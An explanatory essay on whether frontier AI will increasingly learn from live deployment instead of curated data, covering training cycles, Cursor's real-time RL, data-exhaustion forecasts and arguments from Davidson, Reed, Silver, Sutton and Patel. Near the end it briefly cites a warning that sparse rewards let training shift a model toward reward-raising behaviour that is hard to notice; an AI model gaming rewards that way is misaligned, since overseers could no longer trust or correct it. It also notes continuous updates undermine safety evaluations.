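# Will frontier AI learn more from live deployment and less from curated data?

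## What the question asks and how models are trained today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude models. Each is a neural network, a very large set of connected units. Every connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these weights, and learning, in the strict sense, is a change in them.

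Developers do this adjusting before they release a model, mostly on material they have selected, bought or built. The weights don't change after release, so a model can repeat a mistake that a programmer corrected days earlier. But models now do long stretches of real work, which leaves a record of what succeeded and what failed. Developers could train much more on that record, and sooner after the work is done, or they could keep building their own material and use the record only a little. Which of these happens, and how soon, depends first on how training works now.

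### The training cycle

Most developers keep the details of training secret, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented every stage for a family of six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Researchers at the company Cursor also described how they built their coding assistant, Composer, in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

The first stage is pretraining. The network starts with random weights, receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens from a mix of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The team had used other AI models to generate about 10 trillion tokens for this mix. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge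 and uses most of the computing power.

Many developers now add a middle stage of training on smaller and more carefully chosen material. K2-Horizon's middle stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens, including long documents and records of agents at work. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining contains almost no examples of agents acting, a gap these records fill. Cursor similarly took a finished model, Kimi K2.5 (no relation to K2-Horizon), and continued its pretraining on data that was mainly code.

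Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Part of it trains the model to imitate demonstrations of good work. Another part uses human feedback: people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that crowd workers make these comparisons for both models.

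The part of training that has grown most is reinforcement learning (RL). The model acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For this, a developer needs RL environments, which are simulated tasks that the model can attempt repeatedly and a program can score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across this industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the typical example of a copy of a software project with a bug, an instruction to fix the bug, and tests that pass only if the fix works.

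Composer 2 trained on many tasks of this sort, in environments that imitate real sessions in Cursor's editor. The model made several separate attempts at each task, called rollouts, each a chain of actions such as reading a file, editing it, running a command or searching the web. Each attempt earned a reward for correct and succinct code that follows good engineering practice, and the algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. If all attempts at a task score the same, the algorithm has no better ones to favour. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to make.

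At some point the developer stops training and freezes the weights. Developers save many versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training (the K2 Team published 380 for its six models), but they choose one to release, and that is the one that matters for safety testing. Anthropic, which calls its checkpoints snapshots, ran the tests in its system card on the final snapshots unless it noted otherwise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the weights guarantees that the model people use is the one that somebody tested, and that guarantee is lost if the weights keep changing. After release, the developer gathers feedback and repeats the cycle with a successor.

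Developers have long fixed the weights of reinforcement learning systems before use, even though these systems learn by acting. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing against itself and then competed with its learning switched off. The same was true of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, OpenAI Five in the video game Dota 2, and GT Sophy in the racing game Gran Turismo. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and say it worked because the environments were stable or easy to simulate, or because the systems were used only briefly. Other systems do learn from live use. Social media recommendation algorithms adjust to users' interests in real time. In 2021 the ride company Lyft began matching drivers with passengers using a system that kept updating its estimates from the outcomes of its matches, which according to Behdin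 and colleagues brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. Recommenders and ride-matchers automatically receive a simple measure of success after each decision, a click or a completed ride, which a general assistant mostly lacks.

### Curated data and deployment interaction

Everything in the training cycle above is curated data, which a developer selects, commissions or builds before release. Composer's curated data consists of the code used in continued pretraining, the demonstrations and the simulated coding sessions. Deployment interaction is the use of a released model by real users. It includes their prompts, the model's replies and tool calls, the edits users accept or reject, and what later happens to the work.

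Deployment interaction comes from work that somebody wanted done, whereas curated data is produced because somebody wanted training material. For example, one task in CursorBench, the benchmark that Cursor uses to test its models, began as a Cursor engineer's complaint that a job had reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded. The engineer pointed to the code that handled the retries, but the cause was a bug in a separate build tool. Suppose Cursor's model, Composer, rewrites the retry code in live use, and the engineer discards the edit and replaces the faulty build tool. The discarded edit and the engineer's repair are deployment interaction. If Cursor had instead paid a contractor to invent the same bug and write tests for the fix, the result would be curated data, even if the code were identical.

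Some cases are close to the line between live deployment and curated data. Barber and Denain note that companies like Cursor can use data from their users to build training tasks. If Cursor turned the engineer's complaint into a repeatable exercise with an automatic score, the idea would come from live use but the reward would come from the scoring program, so the exercise counts as curated data. Anthropic may also train on its employees' use of unreleased models, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Those employees are doing real work, but their use doesn't count as live deployment because the definition requires a released model.

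### Five forms of learning from deployment

The engineer's correction could affect Composer's later behaviour in five ways. They differ in whether the weights change, which users see the effect, how soon they see it, and whether anyone tests the result first.

1. *Context or external memory only.* The discarded edit stays in the text that Composer receives for the rest of the session, and Composer can take account of it there. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020, as the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts. A product can also store a note, such as "check the build tool first", in a database and supply it again another day. The weights stay the same throughout, and deleting the note removes the lesson.

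2. *Logs used to train the next model months later.* Cursor keeps a record of the session and trains a successor on it together with a great many others. The engineer gets no benefit until that successor arrives. The large developers already use their products' records in roughly this way, subject to users' settings and consent. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names ChatGPT and the coding product Codex as sources, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names chats with its Gemini apps.

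3. *Frequent new checkpoints trained on live use, each tested before release.* The correction becomes part of a reward within hours or days, and everyone gets the new weights if they pass. Composer has in fact reached this point: Cursor has released new checkpoints as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report.

4. *Separate weight updates for each customer or user.* The correction changes the weights that serve the engineer's own company and nobody else's. A cheap method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the main network alone and trains a small set of additional weights on top of it. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models like this. Adaptation counts as learning from deployment only when the material comes from the customer's live use and not from a file of prepared examples. Cursor has said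 that it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

5. *Continuous updates with no test in between.* The weights change as the engineer works, and the next user meets a slightly different model that nobody has examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes this with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot, whose weights shift whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. A research design from Google called Titans goes part of the way. It attaches a small memory module that rewrites its own weights during use while the main network remains fixed.

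A product can fit several of these descriptions. Composer may use the context of a session, learn from the same session that afternoon, and still depend on a large collection of older material. If a customer's private weights changed continuously without tests, the last two descriptions would both apply. The speed of updates alone does not determine which description fits. Users may notice little difference between a new checkpoint every five hours and continuous updates, but a developer who tests a checkpoint can still refuse to release it.

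Context and memory are hard to classify. They make a model more useful to the person who corrected it, which is much of what people want from a model that learns. But they supply no training signal, so if every assistant kept excellent notes but no weights ever changed, models would not have learned more from deployment in the strict sense. Good notes might even lead developers to leave the weights unchanged.

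### Three meanings of "increasingly"

Anyone who claims that models will increasingly learn from live use is predicting at least one of three things: that more of the training signal will come from interactions in deployment, that the delay between use and update will shrink, or that the practice will spread to more models and more kinds of task.

Share is the hardest to pin down, because the answer depends on what one counts. The largest K2-Horizon model saw about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations in its final fine-tuning, roughly 2 per cent of the number in its pretraining. Cursor used more computing power to post-train Composer 1.5, an earlier version, than went into pretraining the model underneath it. If live use supplied half the material in each of these later stages, it would account for about 1 per cent of K2-Horizon's tokens but more than a quarter of the computing power behind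 Composer 1.5. Both figures would be correct, so a person could argue that live use matters, or that it doesn't, by choosing which one to cite.

A real shift would appear as a rising share of deployment data across successive models, measured the same way each time. A developer could also train each model with and without its deployment data and report that leaving the data out reduced performance by a growing amount. Outsiders have little evidence of either kind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model in the European Union must publish a summary of its training content, but the published summaries give broad ranges for the total amount of text and images and no figure for the portion that came from users. "Less from curated data" could also mean either a smaller share or a smaller amount. If training as a whole expands, the curated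 share can fall while developers buy and build more curated material than ever.

Delay is easier to measure. It is the time from a user's action to the first release of weights that the action helped to change. Published dates give only a rough idea of it for the large general-purpose models. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for data in GPT-6 Astra, which reached the European market four weeks later, on 3 September. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out ten months later. The two dates measure different things, since a knowledge cutoff can fall well before the last data of any kind, and neither company dates its user data separately. A shift in delay would mean that a general-purpose frontier model's weights regularly reflected its users' behaviour from the previous few days, not just once in a quick repair after a bad release.

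Range concerns how many developers train models on live use, in which products and for what work. Coding is a favourable place to start because programmers usually keep or discard an edit soon after seeing it, whereas legal advice or a research plan may take months to prove right or wrong. It would count as a shift if several frontier developers updated their main assistants from live use, or if the practice became established in work where results come slowly. More coding tools that learn this way would be weaker evidence.

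The three can change independently, so a prediction can be right about one and wrong about another. Composer, a widely used model, learns from its users within hours, but Jackson and colleagues still describe simulated environments as the main way of training coding models. A general assistant could instead draw half of its post-training data from users' conversations but train on them only once a year, with each conversation months old before it affected the model.

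## Estimates of how long curated data will last

A common argument for expecting more learning from live use is that training sets have grown much faster than people write, so developers will run out of human text and need another source, most obviously their own users. The claim that text will run out rests largely on one forecast, *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024). They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected language models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

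### How Epoch AI counted the text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the web from the number of pages in Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion. They used Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, to estimate that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about 4 bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The inputs are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be anything from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion, so they ran simulations that drew each input from its plausible range. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

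Villalobos and colleagues then made two adjustments. The first lowers the estimate, because a lot of web text is junk. Earlier experiments had found that models do better when developers discard most of it, so the researchers judged that 10 to 40 per cent of the text left after removing duplicates is usable. The second raises the estimate, because a developer can train a model on the same text several times, though it learns less from each pass. Repetition can make a dataset worth between 3 and 15 times its size, but the top of that range takes a wasteful number of passes, so they capped the multiplier at 5.

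If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens passes the filter and repetition triples their value, the result is about 300 trillion "effective" tokens. The web therefore contains perhaps 100 trillion different tokens of good text, which a developer can use about three times over. The 90 per cent interval for the effective total runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of private text, and messaging apps about the same number. Demand grows so fast that adding all of this text would postpone exhaustion by only a year and a half, and they doubted that developers could use most of it.

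### Two projections of demand

The simpler projection is that training sets will keep growing at their past rate, which was 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The largest sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and, at that rate, would pass 300 trillion in about four years.

The other projection starts from computing power, because developers enlarge their datasets to make good use of it. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with N weights and D tokens needs C = 6ND operations. Earlier research had found that a given amount of computing power yields the best model at around 20 tokens per weight, or D = 20N. Together, these give D = √(20C/6), so a hundred times more computing power calls for only ten times more text. Villalobos and colleagues used a forecast of computing power for C that allows for limits on chips,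 electricity and money. The resulting projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows.

They gave the two projections equal weight. Their median estimate was that a training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which the formula converts to roughly 400 trillion tokens, about the size they expected the stock to be by then.

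These dates assume that developers keep to 20 tokens per weight, but many overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text. A smaller model is cheaper to run, which matters a great deal if millions of people will use it. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per weight, which takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same computing power. The text would then run out earlier, in 2027. Meta had already overtrained one of its Llama 3 models by a factor of 10. A simple model of developers' costs and revenues suggested that even a factor of 100 might be profitable, in which case the text would have run out in 2025.

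### How the forecast has fared

The 2024 forecast revised one from two years earlier, when the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. The earlier forecast counted about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, roughly half of them from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers later found that carefully filtered web text can work better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that repeating data does little harm, which raised it another two to five times. The predicted shortage moved later because researchers learned to use text they had dismissed, and that could happen again.

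The dataset sizes published since then have fallen below the trend. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens would give nearly 60 trillion in 2026. This year's largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, most of them synthetic, which is about as many as Llama 3 had in 2024. However, the K2 Team is not a frontier developer, and the leading companies disclose only broad ranges. The investment firm BOND, using Epoch AI's data up to May 2025, gives a much faster growth rate of 250 per cent a year, which would exhaust the stock by early 2027. But that rate is an average over fifteen years, so it is weak evidence of how fast datasets have grown in the last two.

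Computing power is a better guide to what the leading companies are doing. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run whose size is known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundredth of the level at which Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out. If all of that computing power had gone into pretraining at the standard ratio, the formula implies that the run would have used about 41 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the stock. Newer models have probably used more computing power. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. On computing power alone, 2028 still looks like a reasonable estimate of when the text will run out.

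It is less clear whether the extra power will go into pretraining. Each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 reversed the trend after OpenAI's big GPT-4.5 disappointed. Pretraining has since begun to grow again, at least at Google. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that the company had started its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4.

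The period in which forecasts expected text to run out has begun, and no published figure shows a model that has used all of it. The scenario in which text ran out in 2025 looks wrong. But a shortage can become a problem well before all the text has been used. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson judges that limits on good data are already reducing what developers gain from larger pretraining runs, and that progress kept its pace in 2025 because of newer techniques such as RL.

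### One provider's traffic against the stock

Live use seems to offer an enormous supply of data. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API, through which other companies' software calls its models, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 1,380 trillion a month. At that rate, the API processes as many tokens in six and a half days as there are in Epoch AI's entire estimated stock.

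Most of these tokens are not new human writing. When Google announced a similar monthly total for all its products in 2025, The Decoder objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort.

A lot of the tokens that models process in deployment are repeats. A model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's software usually sends the whole session again at every step. Suppose a session has twenty steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, which adds up to 210,000. Only 20,000 of those, about a tenth, are new.

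The model also writes much of the new text itself. Reasoning models produce long stretches of working before they answer. Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*. Permission to train on the text is another issue, because API traffic comes largely from businesses, and Davidson describes a promise never to train on customers' data as the winning sales pitch in that market.

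The remaining tokens need the same treatment as web text, so the last adjustment below keeps a fifth of them after quality filtering and counts that fifth three times. The strict case assumes that each of the first three discounts leaves a tenth of the tokens, and the generous case assumes that each leaves three tenths.

| Trillions of tokens a month | Strict case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Processed by the API | 1,380 | 1,380 |
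| Without repeated context | 138 | 415 |
| Without text the model wrote | 14 | 124 |
| Without data Google may not use | 1.4 | 37 |
| Adjusted for quality and repetition | 0.8 | 22 |
| Time to match 300 trillion | 30 years | 13 months |

The shares are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them. It also depends on how fast traffic grows. Google's API traffic has doubled in about half a year, from the 16 billion tokens a minute that Pichai gave for the previous quarter. If that rate continued, the strict case would take less than three years. But if the growth comes mainly from agents and reasoning, most of the additional tokens are kinds that the table removes.

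This calculation treats users' messages as if they were more web pages, which understates their value. When the engineer in the earlier example discards Composer's edit, the rejection amounts to a few tokens at most and is almost useless as training text. As a reward signal, it could be more useful than a long document because it shows whether a particular piece of work succeeded. The case for learning from live use therefore depends less on how much text users produce than on whether their work contains something developers can't get elsewhere.

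### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. In a shortage of *quantity*, a developer needs more of the same kind of data, such as more Wikipedia articles or more coding environments of the same difficulty. In a shortage of *quality*, the data demonstrate the right skills at too low a level, and the developer might need experts' step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In a shortage of *coverage*, the data don't show the skill at all. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

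Epoch AI's forecast is about the quantity of text, and developers have easier ways to deal with a shortage than learning from users. They can generate text, or they can train larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off. Learning from users isn't an obvious way to improve quality either, because somebody who asks a model for help with a hard proof usually knows less about it than a mathematician the developer could hire.

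Deployment has a real advantage in coverage. If nobody has written down how a particular factory schedules its repairs, a model that works there can still learn it. But a developer can often pay people to fill such a gap with curated data. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. A gap strongly favors deployment only where the developer can't buy a demonstration, or where nobody knows what works until somebody tries it.

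### Davidson and Reed on tacit knowledge

Much of what skilled workers know is tacit, meaning they can do the work but have never written down how. Davidson thinks AI companies could gather this knowledge quickly, but only after what he calls a software intelligence explosion. He expects AI systems to take over AI research, speed it up sharply, and invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. AI could then learn a job from a modest amount of data. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have some 300 years of experience of that job. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

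Davidson argues that a learning method developed inside a data centre could work in a factory, and that people who doubt this confuse trained networks with the methods that train them. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, produced networks that mastered each game.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, replies that a better learner doesn't help without data to learn from. For most jobs, the existing text describes the work but doesn't record it. Training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary without showing it any games. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. Reed concludes that the missing data will come only from deploying models across the economy, unless AI companies rebuild parts of the economy themselves. He also doubts that automated researchers could perfect a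 learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

The two also disagree about speed, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects developers would need months of such recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and delays like these would add several years.

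The delay in Reed's example is plausible, but the example gives little support to his conclusion about deployment. Recordings of TSMC's staff, commissioned by a developer to train a model, are curated data. If they take years to become useful, then curated data is slow to gather, but a model learning on the job might be slower, since TSMC would first have to trust it with a production line. Reed's better argument is about knowledge that can't be recorded because it doesn't exist yet, such as how customers will respond to a new product.

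Davidson's timetable depends on a learning method that nobody has built. He is much less confident about the period before it arrives. He accepts that training in RL environments still seems to generalise poorly, and that developers may have to construct data for most parts of AI research, one workflow at a time. The two men therefore have fairly similar expectations for the next few years.

Access could matter as much as speed, because a company whose advantage lies in what its staff know has good reason not to share that knowledge. Davidson suggests that AI companies could pay very large sums for such data, or train a separate version of the model for that company alone. Training a separate version would count as learning from deployment only if the training data came from the model's own work at the company.

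### What developers buy instead

Developers have so far met these shortages mainly by generating synthetic data and paying people for data. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the result. For example, a model can produce many solutions to mathematics problems and the developer can keep the correct ones, since checking an answer is easier than finding it. Ordinary prose has no such check, and models trained repeatedly on their own output produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, although mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Transformer cites guesses that generating data uses about 20 per cent of developers' computing power, which would mean billions of dollars a year at each leading company.

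The companies also pay outsiders to produce data. Investors and industry insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* put AI developers' spending on data at over $10 billion in a year, nearly all of it from about five companies. Lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates do much of this work, often through contracting firms. One such firm, Handshake, began as a job site for graduates. Its AI training business now brings in nearly $1 billion a year before costs (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*).

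RL environments make up a growing share of data costs. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. Demand is moving from mathematics and coding towards office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, so developers are also using simulations to fill gaps in what their training data covers.

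These sums are small beside the cost of computing. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about as much as the whole industry is estimated to spend on data in a year. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if data became the bottleneck, they would expect spending on data to overtake spending on computing. Spending on data is still much lower, and developers could afford to buy far more, which suggests that a shortage of data isn't yet their main constraint.

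Another explanation is that more money might not buy much more good data. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for frontier developers, told Transformer that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop." If that is right, curated data could become scarce in the fields where good work is hardest to judge. But learning from live use also requires judging the work, and a user's thumbs-up on a legal memo is a weaker check than an expert's review.

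Scarce text therefore leads to learning from live use only if the substitutes fail and users supply what the models lack. Villalobos and colleagues thought the most promising replacements for human text were synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, and more efficient training. They mentioned training on users' messages only as a further possibility, though they expected that models would eventually need some form of real-world learning to surpass what people know about the world. Cursor already turns its users' coding work into new model weights within hours, but a shortage of code can hardly be the reason, since coding has abundant text, plentiful environments, and synthetic data that a program can check.

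## Theoretical arguments for and against learning from live use

The best-known argument for learning from experience is that imitating people is unlikely to produce abilities beyond theirs, which would apply even if text never ran out. Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, make this their main claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They also expect human data to stop helping strong models in mathematics, coding and science, and they want AI to learn mostly by acting and seeing what happens.

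### The era of experience

"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that any fixed procedure for generating training data falls behind as the model improves, but that experience keeps up because a stronger agent gets into more advanced situations and learns from those. The paper's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a program checking each step.

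The other half of Silver and Sutton's argument is about rewards. People who rate a model's answers usually do so before anyone has followed the advice, so training can't favour a good strategy that the raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure the consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from people who have eaten the cake, instead of from an expert's guess about whether the recipe will work. A fitness assistant's reward could be based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's satisfaction could adjust how much each one counts.

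AlphaProof is good evidence that AI can learn from experience, but poor evidence for learning from deployment, because it practised against a proof checker. A proof checker is an RL environment, so AlphaProof's hundred million proofs are curated data. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation in context as learning, so an assistant with fixed weights and a long record of somebody's sleep could belong to their era of experience. The argument about rewards applies more directly to live use, since no developer can simulate whether a particular person will sleep better. But such rewards arrive slowly. Silver and Sutton point out that a drug trial can't finish overnight, and they think delays like this might slow AI self-improvement.

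### The big world hypothesis

Sutton also argues from his big world hypothesis that training before release can't be enough. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent's picture of the world is always approximate and the agent must keep correcting it. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he applied this to work, saying that people become useful in a job by learning what their own clients and colleagues want, and that nobody could have taught them all of that in advance.

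Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make the same argument about simulators in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The Next Web reports that Sutton called any simulation of the world "microscopic" compared with the world itself, and said that nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds.

Some researchers have tried to state the hypothesis precisely. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar et al., 2024) proposes testing agents in a simulated world where extra capacity always helps and the best agent of any finite size never stops learning. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) treats the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, which is its world. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white by a simple rule. An agent there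 would be a finite patch of cells, so it would be smaller than its surroundings however large it grew.

Agents can be scored on "interactivity", which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. In experiments, interactivity is measured as how much lower prediction errors are when an agent keeps learning than when it stops. An agent that stops learning is never optimal in this setting.

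That result depends heavily on the choice of score, which is higher for agents that keep learning. A developer wants to know how many more tasks a model would get right, and a frozen model could fall short of the optimum by too little to matter. The formal framework also leaves open where new learning is stored, since the agent's internal state could include notes as well as weights. The experiments give a reason for caution about updating weights, because deep nonlinear networks, the general kind behind today's models, had trouble sustaining their interactivity.

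### Changes after release

Behdin and colleagues make a narrower, easier-to-check argument for continual learning in what they call measurable deployment, where an agent lacks the resources to reach the best possible behaviour but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. They exclude cases like a checkers program that has solved the game, because it has nothing left to learn.

They identify four sources of change after release. The agent can cause change itself, as when a recommender keeps suggesting one kind of video and its users' tastes shift. The environment can change for unrelated reasons, such as the season or wear in a machine. The goal can change, as when a regulator introduces a new rule. The agent will also meet situations that its training never covered, including rare disasters that it treats as impossible. They demonstrate the problem with a simulated pendulum whose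 joint slowly rusts. A controller with fixed weights eventually fails, while one that keeps learning copes with the extra friction.

Developers can instead retrain a model when it gets worse. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of continual learning, and object mainly that people have to decide when to do it. The loss from waiting depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose a model loses one percentage point of accuracy a month and each update restores it. With updates every six months, the average loss is 3 points. With monthly updates it is half a point, so continuous learning could recover only that remaining half point. If change is slow, developers can get most of the benefit by updating more often, and they can still test each new checkpoint.

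The reward condition also excludes a lot of what general assistants do. Behdin and colleagues contrast a robot vacuum in a factory full of measuring equipment with the same robot in a home, where feedback is sporadic. They concede that an agent with no reward has nothing to learn from.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that reinforcement learning requires tasks that are replayable as well as verifiable, so that many copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Ordering something on Amazon is easy to verify but hard to replay, because Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising its checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models had improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding.

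Developers can get round this problem by building copies of websites, but they can't copy an election, a court case or the market a new business is trying to enter. Whether a business made money usually becomes clear in the end, but that may take years, and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed. Patel concludes that models will have to learn such skills from real work. He also thinks developers are wasting an opportunity, since 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power goes into serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model.

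But deployment gives the model only one real attempt at each of these tasks, and models learn very little from one attempt with current training methods. In his interview with Patel, Sutton proposed having the agent learn to predict the long-term result and rewarding it whenever the predicted result improves. In chess, capturing a piece raises the expected chance of winning, so the agent can learn from the capture immediately. Winning a first big customer could serve the same purpose for a start-up. This works only if the predictions are good, and a chess program can learn to make them from millions of games. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, warns that rare rewards also give the algorithm more room to change a model's behaviour in ways that raise the reward but are hard for anyone to notice.

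### Whether simulation could be enough

The leading developers are betting that a model doesn't need to practise every job. As Patel describes it, a model that has solved millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills, and can then use those abilities to run a business. Lambert thinks OpenAI trained Deep Research, a product that writes long reports from web searches, on shorter browsing and tool-use tasks, and that it combines those skills to produce a report. If he is right, practice on short tasks already helps with longer ones, which gives the developers' bet some support.

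The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it practises but adds little elsewhere. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari agents would apply what they learned in one game to others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a language model starts with a broad knowledge of the world that those agents lacked.

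AI could also build the missing simulators. Patel expects models to become good enough at coding to produce accurate copies of complicated websites. For expensive or dangerous work in the physical world, *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes learning a simulator from records of real interactions and then training agents inside it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, learns quickly by playing dozens of simulated steps for every step in a real Atari game. Patel says it would probably beat a person if both had two hours to learn an unfamiliar game. He suggests that future models could rehearse a user's work in this way, which he calls dreaming, but he considers the idea speculative because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a video game.

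Sutton is right that no simulator can capture the whole world, but a simulated checkout page only has to resemble a real one. If AI gets good at building simulators, most of the practice, and so most of the training signal, could come from simulated tasks. Live use would still help show what to simulate and where the simulation is wrong.

### Long context and Patel's comparison

Models might also learn on the job without changing their weights. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model could hold six months of work in its context, it might learn the job there. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its actions succeeded.

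Patel compares learning from context with learning from training data, using Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. As the model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, which it uses to generate later tokens. The cache grows by about 320 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits, per token. The weights take up 16 bits each, or about 1.1 trillion bits in total. Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.075 bits of space in the weights for each training token. The model therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage for a token in its context as for a token in its training data. Patel uses this difference to explain why models learn quickly from their context but need an enormous number of examples in training.

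The ratio compares storage space, though, and a model doesn't learn 35 million times more from a token in context. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 17 bits, so most of the 2.6 million bits can't be new information. They record how the token relates to the text before it, in a form that is easy for the model to use. The figure for the weights is also unusually low because Meta trained this model on far more text than the standard 20 tokens per weight. At that standard, the figure would be 0.8 bits.

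The comparison is more useful for estimating memory requirements. At 320 kilobytes per token, a context of a million tokens needs 320 gigabytes of memory, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed for the weights. Each user also needs a separate cache, whereas many users can share one copy of the weights. Newer designs compress the cache or read only parts of it, and Patel himself doubts that memory is the main obstacle.

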